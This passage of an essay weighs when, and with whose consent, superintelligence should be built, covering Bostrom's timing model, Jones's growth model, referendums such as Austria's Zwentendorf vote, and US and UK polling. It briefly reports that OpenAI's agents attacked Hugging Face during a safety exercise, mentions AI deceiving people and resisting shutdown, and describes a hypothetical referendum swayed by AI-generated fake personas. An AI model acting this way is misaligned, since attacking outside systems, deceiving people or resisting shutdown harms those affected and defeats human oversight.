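| How much the risk falls each year | Starts at 5 per cent | Starts at 20 per cent | Starts at 50 per cent | Starts at 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
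| Not at all | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1 per cent | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10 per cent | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 per cent | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 per cent | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every two years, which is a fall of 29 per cent a year, the best wait is 3.2 years. The best wait is shorter if the risk falls by either 10 or 50 per cent a year, because slow research reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths during the wait, and fast research soon reduces it enough to launch. The less safety researchers achieve each year, the more dangerous the launch that the formula favours. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the formula favours launching when the risk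 reaches about 19 per cent, and if research achieves nothing, it favours launching at once even at 80 per cent.

Small differences in what people want can change these numbers a lot. With a 20 per cent starting risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 8.1 months. Discounting the future by 3 per cent a year lengthens it to 2.6 years. If life after success is also twice as good, it is best not to wait at all. If, in addition, extra years are worth less to people who already expect many, the best wait is 1.1 years.

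Bostrom's death rate makes waiting look worse than it is. If one person in 40 died each year, that would be about 200 million deaths, more than three times the 62 million implied by his daily figure. The figures differ because he gives everyone the same constant death rate, whereas most living people are young enough to face little risk of dying for decades. The table below shows the simplified formula's results for different death rates, with the same 20 per cent starting risk halving every two years.

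| Whose death rate | Chance of dying each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman of 80 in poor health (invented figure) | 5 per cent | 1.3 years | 13 per cent |
| Bostrom's average person | 2.5 per cent | 3.1 years | 7 per cent |
| The world's population today | 0.8 per cent | 6.3 years | 2 per cent |
| A healthy person of 20 | 0.07 per cent | 13 years | 0.2 per cent |

Using the real death rate doubles the wait and cuts the risk at launch by two thirds, though the wait should be slightly shorter than 6.3 years because today's population will die faster as it ages. The table also shows why people could reasonably disagree about when to launch. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose or less time to wait. He concludes that a society that prioritizes its worst-off members should hurry more,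 but allows that a grandmother might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and could use its abilities in their own work. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and until then the risk it poses falls by 5 per cent a year. Once researchers have the system, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months and 25 per cent for the following year, then slowly again.

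If the risk starts at 20 per cent, five years of research before AGI would lower it to about 15 per cent, while 16 months of work on the system itself would lower it to about 10 per cent. The best plan in this scenario is to reach AGI as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch then comes 3.7 years earlier than it would without any plan.

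The advice rests on two assumptions that events in 2026 have weakened. The first is that a catastrophe can happen only at launch, so in the model a system under study is harmless. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and a much more capable system might do its worst damage before anyone decided to release it. The second is that the leading developer can wait without losing its lead. The ideal pause in this scenario is 16 months, but Bostrom estimates that lead at a few months. A company that had hurried to reach AGI first would then have to pause while its rivals caught up.

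Bostrom also warns that a badly made pause could be worse than none. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to accept a later, more useful one. If it covered only some countries, less careful developers elsewhere would carry on. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced abruptly when it ended. He shares the fears that a halt would become permanent or help a government entrench itself. He is more favourable to a leader that spends its own head start on safety, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

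On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replied that several of these are dangers of a failed pause, and that competition between countries and the political fight over AI had begun without a pause. That is fair, but a government choosing a policy has to consider how likely the policy is to fail. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

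### What the calculation leaves out

Critics attacked Bostrom most for counting only the interests of people who are already alive. One reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's existence on a slim chance of living forever. Another asked readers to imagine a deal that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the remaining 3 per cent 1,400 years each. In the simplest model, this is exactly as good as a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies. Most people would call the deal monstrous, even though, unlike the gamble, it guarantees survivors who could have children.

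In his replies to readers, Bostrom said the 97 per cent limit showed only when life expectancy would rise, and did not make the risk "acceptable". He would not base his whole ethics on counting only people now alive, but he thinks this way of judging deserves some weight alongside others. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker defence of the paper's conclusion, which calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without adding that it is appropriate only if future generations don't count. Häggström accuses Bostrom of making a reckless recommendation while leaving himself a way to disown it.

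Another reader tested how much the omission matters by changing the model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the recommended wait rises from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch drops from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. At least in this case, a modest concern for the future is enough to overturn the advice to hurry.

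Existing people also want things other than long and pleasant lives. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that they want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Häggström suspects that few ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours building sooner, so the two may roughly cancel out. He also thought that AI could help people understand the world, which most of them already find mysterious.

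The cancelling works for living relatives but not for the wish to have descendants, because launching sooner can't help ancestors who have already died. Bostrom accepts that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he leaves to future work.

Several readers complained that he treats superintelligence as the only route to much longer lives. Other medicine might slow ageing, or future doctors might revive people whose bodies or brains had been preserved at very low temperatures. Suppose there is a chance s that one of these routes gives people the same 1,400 years without superintelligence, and in time for those alive now. The highest risk worth taking then becomes

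(1 − s) × 97 per cent.

If s is one half, the limit is about 49 per cent, and if s is nine tenths, it is about 10 per cent. Bostrom agreed that progress on longevity would justify a longer wait, and his paper includes scenarios in which death rates fall before launch. But he thinks progress has been slow and that few people want to be frozen. The scenarios show what a breakthrough would change but don't estimate how likely one is, and the formula shows that this likelihood matters a great deal.

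Narrower AI is also an alternative to choosing between superintelligence and nothing. It could speed up medical research, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, and it might improve how people reason and cooperate, which would make a later decision about superintelligence less dangerous. These benefits would come gradually, without one enormous gamble. Bostrom doubts that systems short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, since new drugs need long trials and then have to reach patients around the world. He also fears that such systems could spread biological weapons or provoke wars, which would make a long wait more dangerous.

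Drugs designed by a superintelligence would need testing and distribution too, although in his model death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. If the treatments took ten years to arrive, the highest risk worth taking would drop only from 97 to 96 per cent, because the expected gain in life is so long. Unequal access would matter much more. If only 1 per cent of people ever received the treatments, the other 99 per cent would run the risk for no benefit. The average remaining life would rise from 40 years to about 54, and the highest risk worth taking would drop to 25 per cent.

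### People who do not exist yet

In this paper, Bostrom takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which judges an action only by its effects on people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who may ever live. The person-affecting view is appealing because a couple who decide not to have a child have not harmed the child, and it seems strange to say that humanity wrongs people by never creating them. The impersonal view explains why most people would still think it terrible if everyone alive died peacefully and left no descendants.

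Both views have awkward consequences. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. If a government buries nuclear waste carelessly, the people it poisons in 300 years might never have existed under a safer policy, so someone with a strict person-affecting view has trouble explaining what the government did wrong. The impersonal view can imply that people should make extreme sacrifices for tiny gains. In a 2013 paper that Häggström quotes, Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk to humanity's future by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

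Bostrom took the impersonal view in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He estimated that every second of delay in settling other stars loses trillions of potential lives, but concluded that safety matters far more than speed. If a good future would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of it, so it would be worth waiting that long to make humanity's survival one percentage point more likely. He also recognised in the paper that speed matters more to someone who counts only existing people, so his 2026 result is less of a reversal than it looks.

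The figure of 10 million years applies only if humanity stays safe while it waits. The timing formula can include other dangers if m₀ is the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity. If that chance is 0.1 per cent (an invented figure), and the risk from AI again starts at 20 per cent and halves every two years, the best wait is about 12 years, until the risk is 0.3 per cent. The impersonal view therefore also gives a reason to build superintelligence eventually, provided that it would remove the other dangers. But the best wait is about four times as long as under Bostrom's 2026 assumptions, and the risk at launch is less than a twentieth as high.

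### Jones's growth model

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept for economic growth. In his basic model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years to use AI before switching it off for good and keeping the gains.

How long to run AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people who are already well off. Jones first assumes that each 10 per cent rise in consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, however rich the person is. If that amount is 0.1 and a year of life today is worth 6, a year of life after T years of AI is worth 6 + 0.1T. Running AI for one more year adds 0.1 but carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone, an expected loss of 1 per cent of that value. The planner should therefore stop when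 the value reaches 10, after 40 years. People would then be about 55 times richer if they survived, but the chance that everyone had died would be about one in three.

Economists often assume that the value of extra money falls faster than this as people get richer. Under a standard version of that assumption, Jones's planner stops after less than five years, when people are about 57 per cent richer, and accepts a total risk of about 4 per cent. Someone who already lives comfortably gains little from a second car or a bigger house and would lose a great deal by dying.

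Tom Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) summarises the model and extends it to include growth without AI and the chance that a pause would make AI safer. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code, and the corrected version favoured a pause under some assumptions where the original had not.

When Jones also considers AI that helps people live longer, the planner accepts far more risk, even if extra money quickly loses its value. Both the gain and the danger are then measured in years of life, and extra years do not lose value the way extra money does. Jones and Bostrom reach similar results by different methods. Greater wealth alone justifies only a small risk for people who are already comfortable, so the case for accepting a large risk depends on much longer lives and on how likely people are to get them some other way.

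## Whether the public must agree first

Even a person who would accept Bostrom's gamble might object to a company taking it on her behalf. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the situation to a taxi ride. A family is about to cross a canal when the drawbridge begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane family would decline. Häggström then considers Sam Altman's decision, still to come at the time, on whether to release OpenAI's model GPT-5. A useful product does more good than saving five minutes, but eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, nobody knows the probability of disaster, and Altman, unlike the taxi driver, had not asked the people he would put at risk.

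OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and no catastrophe followed. But a family would have good reason to complain if their driver attempted a dangerous jump without asking them, even if the car landed safely.

### The consent argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody may impose a grave risk of death on other people without their agreement.
2. Building superintelligence would impose such a risk on everyone.
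3. People have not agreed to it.
4. Therefore nobody may build superintelligence until they do.

The conclusion allows superintelligence to be built if the public agrees, so it is weaker than a permanent ban. Even someone who thinks superintelligence is very likely to turn out well could accept the argument, just as a patient can resent an operation that cured her if the surgeon never asked for her consent.

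Hardly anyone disputes that the public has not agreed to the building of superintelligence. In an interview for CBS's *60 Minutes* that aired in November 2025, the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. He was uneasy that a few companies and a few people were making these decisions, but he proposed regulation rather than a vote. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that Congress had passed no law requiring developers to test their models for safety.

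The evidence of grave risk is strong but imprecise. Häggström notes that Amodei himself once put the danger at 10 to 25 per cent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. With cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10 per cent. But the experts were judging AI in general, and they counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so these figures are weak evidence about extinction. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model, so that uncertainty counts against them.

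The first premise is the most open to attack. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people endanger others every day by driving to work or passing on the flu, so a risk to other people's lives isn't enough to settle the matter. Häggström agrees about tiny risks, and would not object to a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of killing his family, which is far less than the danger of crossing a street. The premise therefore needs the word "grave", and people will disagree about which risks are grave.

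Driving is a poor example for Decker, though, because societies have in a way agreed to its risks, while no legislature has yet decided what chance of extinction is acceptable. Legislatures set speed limits, require licences and insurance, and can tighten the rules when too many people die. Most of the people at risk also use the roads.

### Who would have to agree

In medicine, each patient can refuse treatment. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection to extending this rule to large engineering projects. If everyone affected has a veto, almost nothing that affects many people can go ahead. Without a veto, people cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks such an arrangement should not count as informed consent. In a later reply to Bostrom, Häggström concedes that asking literally everyone would amount to "a blanket prohibition" on superintelligence.

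The risk a group will accept depends on whose consent is required. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI, and puts his own at 2 per cent. Suppose that five people have Faust parameters of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 20 per cent, and that they agree about the size of the risk. If all five must consent, they will accept no risk. If a majority is enough, they will accept up to 1 per cent. If the person with the highest parameter runs the AI company and decides alone, all five could face a risk of up to 20 per cent.

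Häggström therefore asks for collective agreement. In 2025 he wanted elections in which AI risk was the central issue and voters were well informed. In his reply to Bostrom he called consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" a reasonable minimum. The Future of Life Institute's Statement is less specific and requires only "strong public buy-in", according to Transformer. Several procedures might meet these demands, and they differ most in how they treat foreigners.

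| Who agrees | What their agreement would settle | Position of people in other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Every individual | Everything, but one refusal stops the project | Each person has a veto |
| A majority of the world's people | Whether most people accept the risk | Their votes count equally, but the rest of the world can outvote a whole country |
| A national legislature | What companies in that country may do | No vote, though their governments can negotiate |
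| A national referendum | The same, with a direct mandate on one question | No vote |
| A citizens' assembly | What a group chosen by lot thinks after studying the question | A voice only if the organisers recruit worldwide |

A majority vote of the world's people fits the argument best because the risk is worldwide, but no institution could hold one. The United Nations General Assembly gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Many governments do not hold free elections and would be unlikely to run a free vote on AI.

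A national legislature can stop a company. According to Axios, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, so Congress at least has a proposal to consider. But Americans make up only about 4 per cent of the world's population. A congressional ban would protect Kenyans, for example, from American projects without needing their permission, while congressional approval would expose them to a risk that only Americans had accepted.

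A Swiss popular initiative would have required local consent for nuclear plants, to give the people most exposed to the danger a say. Swissvotes says supporters filed it in 1976 with more than 120,000 signatures. Voters in the host commune, its neighbours and every canton within 30 kilometres would have had to agree. The government objected that regional votes should not bind federal authorities, and that requiring a majority of all eligible voters would count people who stayed at home as opponents. Swiss voters narrowly rejected the initiative in 1979. It would have given no vote to Germans living just across the Rhine, and a similar rule for superintelligence would have to cover the whole planet. If every country had to agree, each would have a veto, and the rule would be nearly as strict as requiring every individual's consent.

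A referendum lets people decide one question separately from the other issues that divide the parties. Blazsek (2025) proposed a national referendum on the fundamental questions of AI in *Written Evidence by Dr Virág Blazsek*, submitted to a UK parliamentary committee. The United States, which has most of the leading companies, could not easily hold one because it has no procedure for a binding national referendum. Wording the question would also be difficult. Steven Boykey Sidley, who wants a vote, admits in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick that he has "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper". Separate votes on each new model would hide the total risk, so a sensible ballot would have to ask about the whole series of models.

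AI could also corrupt the vote. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* describes a hypothetical referendum in which thousands of invented people, such as worried mothers and retired soldiers, argue for a measure in online forums, and the measure passes with 58 per cent of the vote. The companies seeking public consent would own some of the best tools for swaying voters, so the result would show public agreement only if voters knew who was trying to persuade them.

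A citizens' assembly avoids some of this, because its members are few and have time to question experts. The EPFL AI Center organised one with partners in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. According to the center, the assembly's members described AI as developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and urged the authorities to act without delay. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks such bodies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue would have assemblies set limits on emergency powers in advance, but leave specialists to diagnose technical incidents.

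Whether to build superintelligence is largely a question of how much risk to bear, so it suits an assembly well. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) calls for a permanent world assembly chosen by lot, with members serving at most two or three years. An assembly of 1,000 people that represented the world in proportion to population would have about 40 American members and about 350 Indian or Chinese members. They could tell governments what informed people of many nations think, but nobody would have authorised them to accept a risk for the other eight billion. Their finding would be most useful as advice to a body that could act on it.

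### Townhall's reply

A clip of Cooper's exchange with Amodei spread again in late November 2026, and Townhall, a conservative American site, responded as though the interview were new. Townhall argued that Amodei and Altman were not elected and should not have been. In its view, voting lets people consent to those who govern them and remove them, but it doesn't produce the right answers an economy needs. Fear tends to outweigh everything else, it argued, so a society that voted on every invention would probably stop inventing. It said customers already steer AI by what they buy, and elected governments are there to regulate its effects. It added that the American founders distrusted direct democracy and had the public act through representatives.

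The distinction between legitimacy and competence is sound, but it does not answer the consent argument, which is about legitimacy. Medicine separates the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* observes that a patient without medical training can veto a treatment that many expert physicians recommend. She has this right because the body is hers. Townhall also writes that democracy belongs in deciding who holds power and how far it reaches, and a machine that might disempower humanity surely raises that question.

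Voters may also be more competent than Townhall suggests. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. With 10,001 voters, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time if each voter is right 51 per cent of the time, but wrong about 98 per cent of the time if each is right only 49 per cent of the time. A fear that misled most people slightly would therefore be very damaging. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes the political theorist Hélène Landemore's more optimistic argument that people who think in different ways and deliberate together outperform individual experts. Neither argument shows that the public is good at estimating the chance that an AI system will escape, but specialists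 disagree widely about that too, and they have no special authority over how large a chance is worth taking.

The claim that fear would stop progress is too strong. Swiss voters decide national questions several times a year, yet Switzerland ranked first in the World Intellectual Property Organization's innovation index every year from 2011 to 2025. In 1998 the Swiss rejected, by two to one, an initiative that would have banned genetically modified animals and the release of modified crops. A 2005 vote gives Townhall's view some support, because the Swiss then approved a five-year halt to growing modified crops, which parliament has since extended several times. Voters do sometimes block useful things, but the consent argument covers only technologies that put everyone in grave danger. A country could vote on those and leave almost every other invention to the market.

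Buying a product could count as agreement only if consent can be implied. In *Consenting to geoengineering*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong distinguishes explicit, implied and hypothetical consent to deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, and warns against assuming that only explicit consent counts. A patient who rolls up her sleeve for an injection has agreed without saying so. But she knows what the gesture means, could leave instead, and accepts the risk only for herself. Someone who pays for AI help with her emails may not know that the money supports work on superintelligence. Even if she knows, she has no authority to accept the risk for her neighbours.

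The market also doesn't deter companies from taking this risk as much as it should. A company can lose no more than it is worth, so one worth $2 trillion that caused a disaster and lost everything would lose about $250 for each person alive. If everyone died, customers could not penalize the company.

Townhall's argument is stronger when applied to elected governments. American voters chose the president and Congress, who could ban superintelligence and have not done so, and a republic allows representatives to accept risks for the people they represent. A deliberate vote by Congress after a public debate would answer much of the consent argument within the United States. But Congress has not held that vote, and regulating the effects afterwards would be useless if superintelligence caused human extinction. People in other countries also have no say in American elections.

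### The people who might have been cured

Refusing to build superintelligence could lead to many deaths, judging by Bostrom's figures for deaths during a delay, and nobody would have asked the people it might have cured whether they agreed.

The objection defeats a rule that everyone must agree to anything that might cost lives. Building superintelligence and refusing to build it might both cost lives, so each would need unanimous consent. People will disagree, so the rule would forbid both, although the world has to do one or the other. Anyone who wants to keep individual vetoes must therefore explain why imposing a danger needs more agreement than withholding a benefit.

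Many people think that putting someone at risk without consent is different from failing to prevent a death. A doctor may not risk a stranger's life without the stranger's consent to save a patient, even though the patient never agreed to die. But a government that locked up a safe, working vaccine could not excuse itself by saying it had merely done nothing. Superintelligence is unlike that vaccine because nobody has built it and its safety is in dispute. If developers could show that it was safe, refusing it would look much more like locking up the vaccine.

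In a related dispute, critics say that solar geoengineering, which is meant to cool the planet, must not go ahead without the consent of states and their citizens. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, reply that consent is not absolute and that others can override a refusal. The same could be true of superintelligence if refusing it would cause enough harm. Somebody would still have to judge how much harm, and an AI company that did so would be judging its own project.

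A collective vote deals with the objection better, because the sick can take part. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, nobody has asked sick and dying people whether they want to put their families in severe danger for the chance of a cure. Some would say yes, and their votes should count. The objection also applies across borders, since an American ban might delay treatments for people in Peru, who would have no vote on it. Foreigners therefore have a stake in a decision to ban superintelligence as well as in a decision to build it.

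### Austria's vote on a finished power plant

The Austrian government built a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube west of Vienna, for about eight billion schillings. By autumn 1978 the plant had passed its tests and the fuel had arrived. The Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, wanted to open it. His party had a majority in parliament and could have approved the opening alone, but it did not want to take sole responsibility, according to Forum Politische Bildung's *1978* (1998). In June its leaders decided to call a referendum, when polls suggested that about 60 per cent of voters were in favour. On 5 November Austrians voted on a law that would have allowed the plant to start.

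| Choice | Votes | Share of valid votes | Share of registered voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1,606,777 | 50.47 per cent | 31.6 per cent |
| Yes | 1,576,709 | 49.53 per cent | 31.0 per cent |

The margin was 30,068 votes, so 15,035 people switching from No to Yes would have changed the result. Some accounts give a margin of under 30,000 because they use the provisional count that the interior minister read out that evening, which *The year 1978* reproduces. Turnout was 64.1 per cent, so the plant would have failed by a wide margin under the Swiss initiative's requirement of a majority of all eligible voters.

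Many voters were also judging the chancellor. Kreisky hinted during the campaign that he might resign if he lost. According to *1974–1978*, a page from the House of Austrian History (hdgö), this made members of the opposition People's Party especially active against the plant. A study published the following year found that some of the party's voters who liked nuclear power voted No out of loyalty, while many Social Democrats who disliked it stayed at home. The researchers thought these effects roughly cancelled out. Kreisky did not resign, and in 1979 his party won its best result ever. The referendum had let voters reject his power plant and still keep his government, which they could not have done in an ordinary election.

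The referendum itself defeated only one law. Kreisky and his colleagues feared that the plant's owners might go to court for an operating licence, so in December 1978 parliament banned nuclear power generation in Austria. The owners later claimed 7.2 billion schillings in compensation and lost. In 1980 more than 421,000 people signed a petition to lift the ban, but it failed, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 ended the plans to open Zwentendorf. Public refusal can therefore hold for decades, even after a country has paid for a plant, though in Austria it needed a law to back it.

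Austrians could wait to vote until their nuclear plant was complete, because it was harmless until somebody loaded the fuel. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so superintelligence could do harm before its release, and the public would have to vote before a company built it. Austrians could also study reactors that other countries had run for years, and they had a precise question about a single plant. Austria's parliament had to call the referendum, and it did so because Kreisky's governing party wanted to share the blame. A government content to let companies decide would have no such motive.

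Austria's vote also included only Austrians and applied only within Austria. Vorarlberg, in the far west of the country, voted 84 per cent No, while Czechoslovaks living much closer to Zwentendorf had no say. In December 1978, the month Austria passed its ban, Czechoslovakia connected a new reactor to its grid at Bohunice, less than 100 kilometres from the Austrian border, without any vote by Austrians.

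## What surveys show about public opinion

No country has held a referendum on superintelligence, so polls are the closest measure of public opinion. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports one of the few polls that asked about it directly. In that poll, 64 per cent of American adults said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent wanted it developed as quickly as possible. The Institute published the poll alongside its Statement calling for a prohibition, so it had an interest in the result.

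### The Institute's question

Bryson Gillette, which ran the poll, questioned 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the description that respondents read. The description defined superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the Statement's definition, and mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". It was fairly balanced, though a line about superhuman AI possibly arriving within weeks of expert-level AI may have alarmed some respondents.

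According to Transformer, 30 per cent of respondents thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34 per cent would allow it after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe, for a total of 64 per cent. Another 16 per cent accepted development either through normal business processes or as fast as possible. Most of the rest had mixed views.

Among those surveyed, opponents of building superhuman AI under present conditions outnumbered supporters by four to one, which is very far from the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The four-to-one ratio is a fairer summary, because Tegmark's figure includes everyone who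 did not choose the fastest option, even those who were unsure or would let companies carry on as usual.

Bryson Gillette also tested what respondents knew about current AI. Among high scorers, 72 per cent opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions, against 49 per cent of low scorers. But the quiz asked whether AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down, so people who had read about the dangers would have scored better for that reason alone. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that opposition doesn't come from ignorance. Respondents who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were friendlier to the industry, and 46 per cent of them supported unrestricted development.

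### Worry about AI

Polls on AI measure at least worry, a wish for a slower pace, and support for a ban. Worry is the most common and the easiest to measure. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample surveys of Americans and finds more negative than positive views in every one. It leaves out polls of volunteers who sign up online because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3 per cent did.

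The wording still affected the size of the gap. The table's figures come from Roser, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and, for the Annenberg Public Policy Center, The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*.

| Pollster | What people compared | Negative | Positive | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 3,488 adults, June 2026 | Concern and excitement about more AI in daily life | 52 per cent | 9 per cent | 37 per cent |
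| Annenberg, 2026 | Good and bad effects on the country over ten years | 42 per cent | 17 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Quinnipiac, 1,397 adults, March 2026 | Harm and good | 55 per cent | 34 per cent | None |

Quinnipiac offered no middle answer and found far more optimists than a survey that did. If they had to choose, many people who call themselves "equally concerned and excited" would presumably pick a side, and a fair number would pick the hopeful one.

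When Quinnipiac asked Americans in September 2026, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38 per cent said very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. But in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. A ban on superintelligence would do little about harm that people can already cause with existing models.

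### A slower pace and a ban

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

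Most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly before autumn 2026, when Anthropic employees warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 per cent in February, with another 16 per cent saying they were unsure. A YouGov poll (2026) put the share at 71 per cent in May.

Thinking that AI is moving too fast doesn't commit anyone to stopping it. The table shows what people chose when pollsters offered stronger measures.

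| Poll | Respondents | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Never develop superhuman AI, 30 per cent; only once safe and controllable, 34 per cent |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, 30 per cent; slow down, 47 per cent; same pace, 14 per cent; faster, 5 per cent |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Pause, 48 per cent; continue, 31 per cent; don't know, 22 per cent |
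| Opinium for LBC, September 2026 | UK adults | Stop the most powerful AI altogether, 18 per cent; pause it until stronger safeguards exist, 37 per cent |

The Quinnipiac breakdown comes from El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, and the sample comes from 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports the American part of Politico's survey, and LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports Opinium's survey.

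Between 18 and 30 per cent of respondents wanted a permanent end to development when pollsters offered that option. Support rose to about half or more when the answers included a temporary halt. Many people prefer slowing down when they can choose it, which explains why Quinnipiac found 30 per cent for stopping in the same month that Politico found 48 per cent for a pause. The polls also differed in subject, since the Institute asked about superhuman AI and Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", which many respondents probably took to mean something like the chatbots they know.

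CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI development but that very few wanted to stop it completely. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for the survey on 16–18 September.

Responses in Britain also depend on what the technology is called. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) reported that just 21 per cent of British adults thought trying to create superintelligence was a good idea. Yet a ban on new AI research was the only policy in the same survey that more people called a bad idea than a good one, so the public can evidently dislike the goal and still want the research. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) puts British support for halting "the quick development of superintelligence" at 73 per cent. ControlAI campaigns for a ban, and its wording is ambiguous, because someone who wanted superintelligence built slowly could also agree.

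Other surveys ask about each policy separately. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes one scale for slowing AI and another for banning it, so people could support both. But the ban scale averages answers about AI smarter than humans, very large data centres and sentient robots, so it can't isolate opinion on superintelligence. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues reported the answers separately for a 2023 American survey, in which 63 per cent supported banning AI smarter than humans, about twice the Institute's 30 per cent for "never". People in the 2023 survey could support a ban without comparing it with a milder policy, and nobody told them it would be permanent.

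### China, cures and jobs

Most Americans want the United States to compete with China on AI, but most put safety first when asked to choose. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69 per cent said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China, while 81 per cent said safety should come before staying ahead in innovation.

Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a similar result for 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. Eight in ten wanted careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording slightly favored the first option, because few people will say they oppose being careful.

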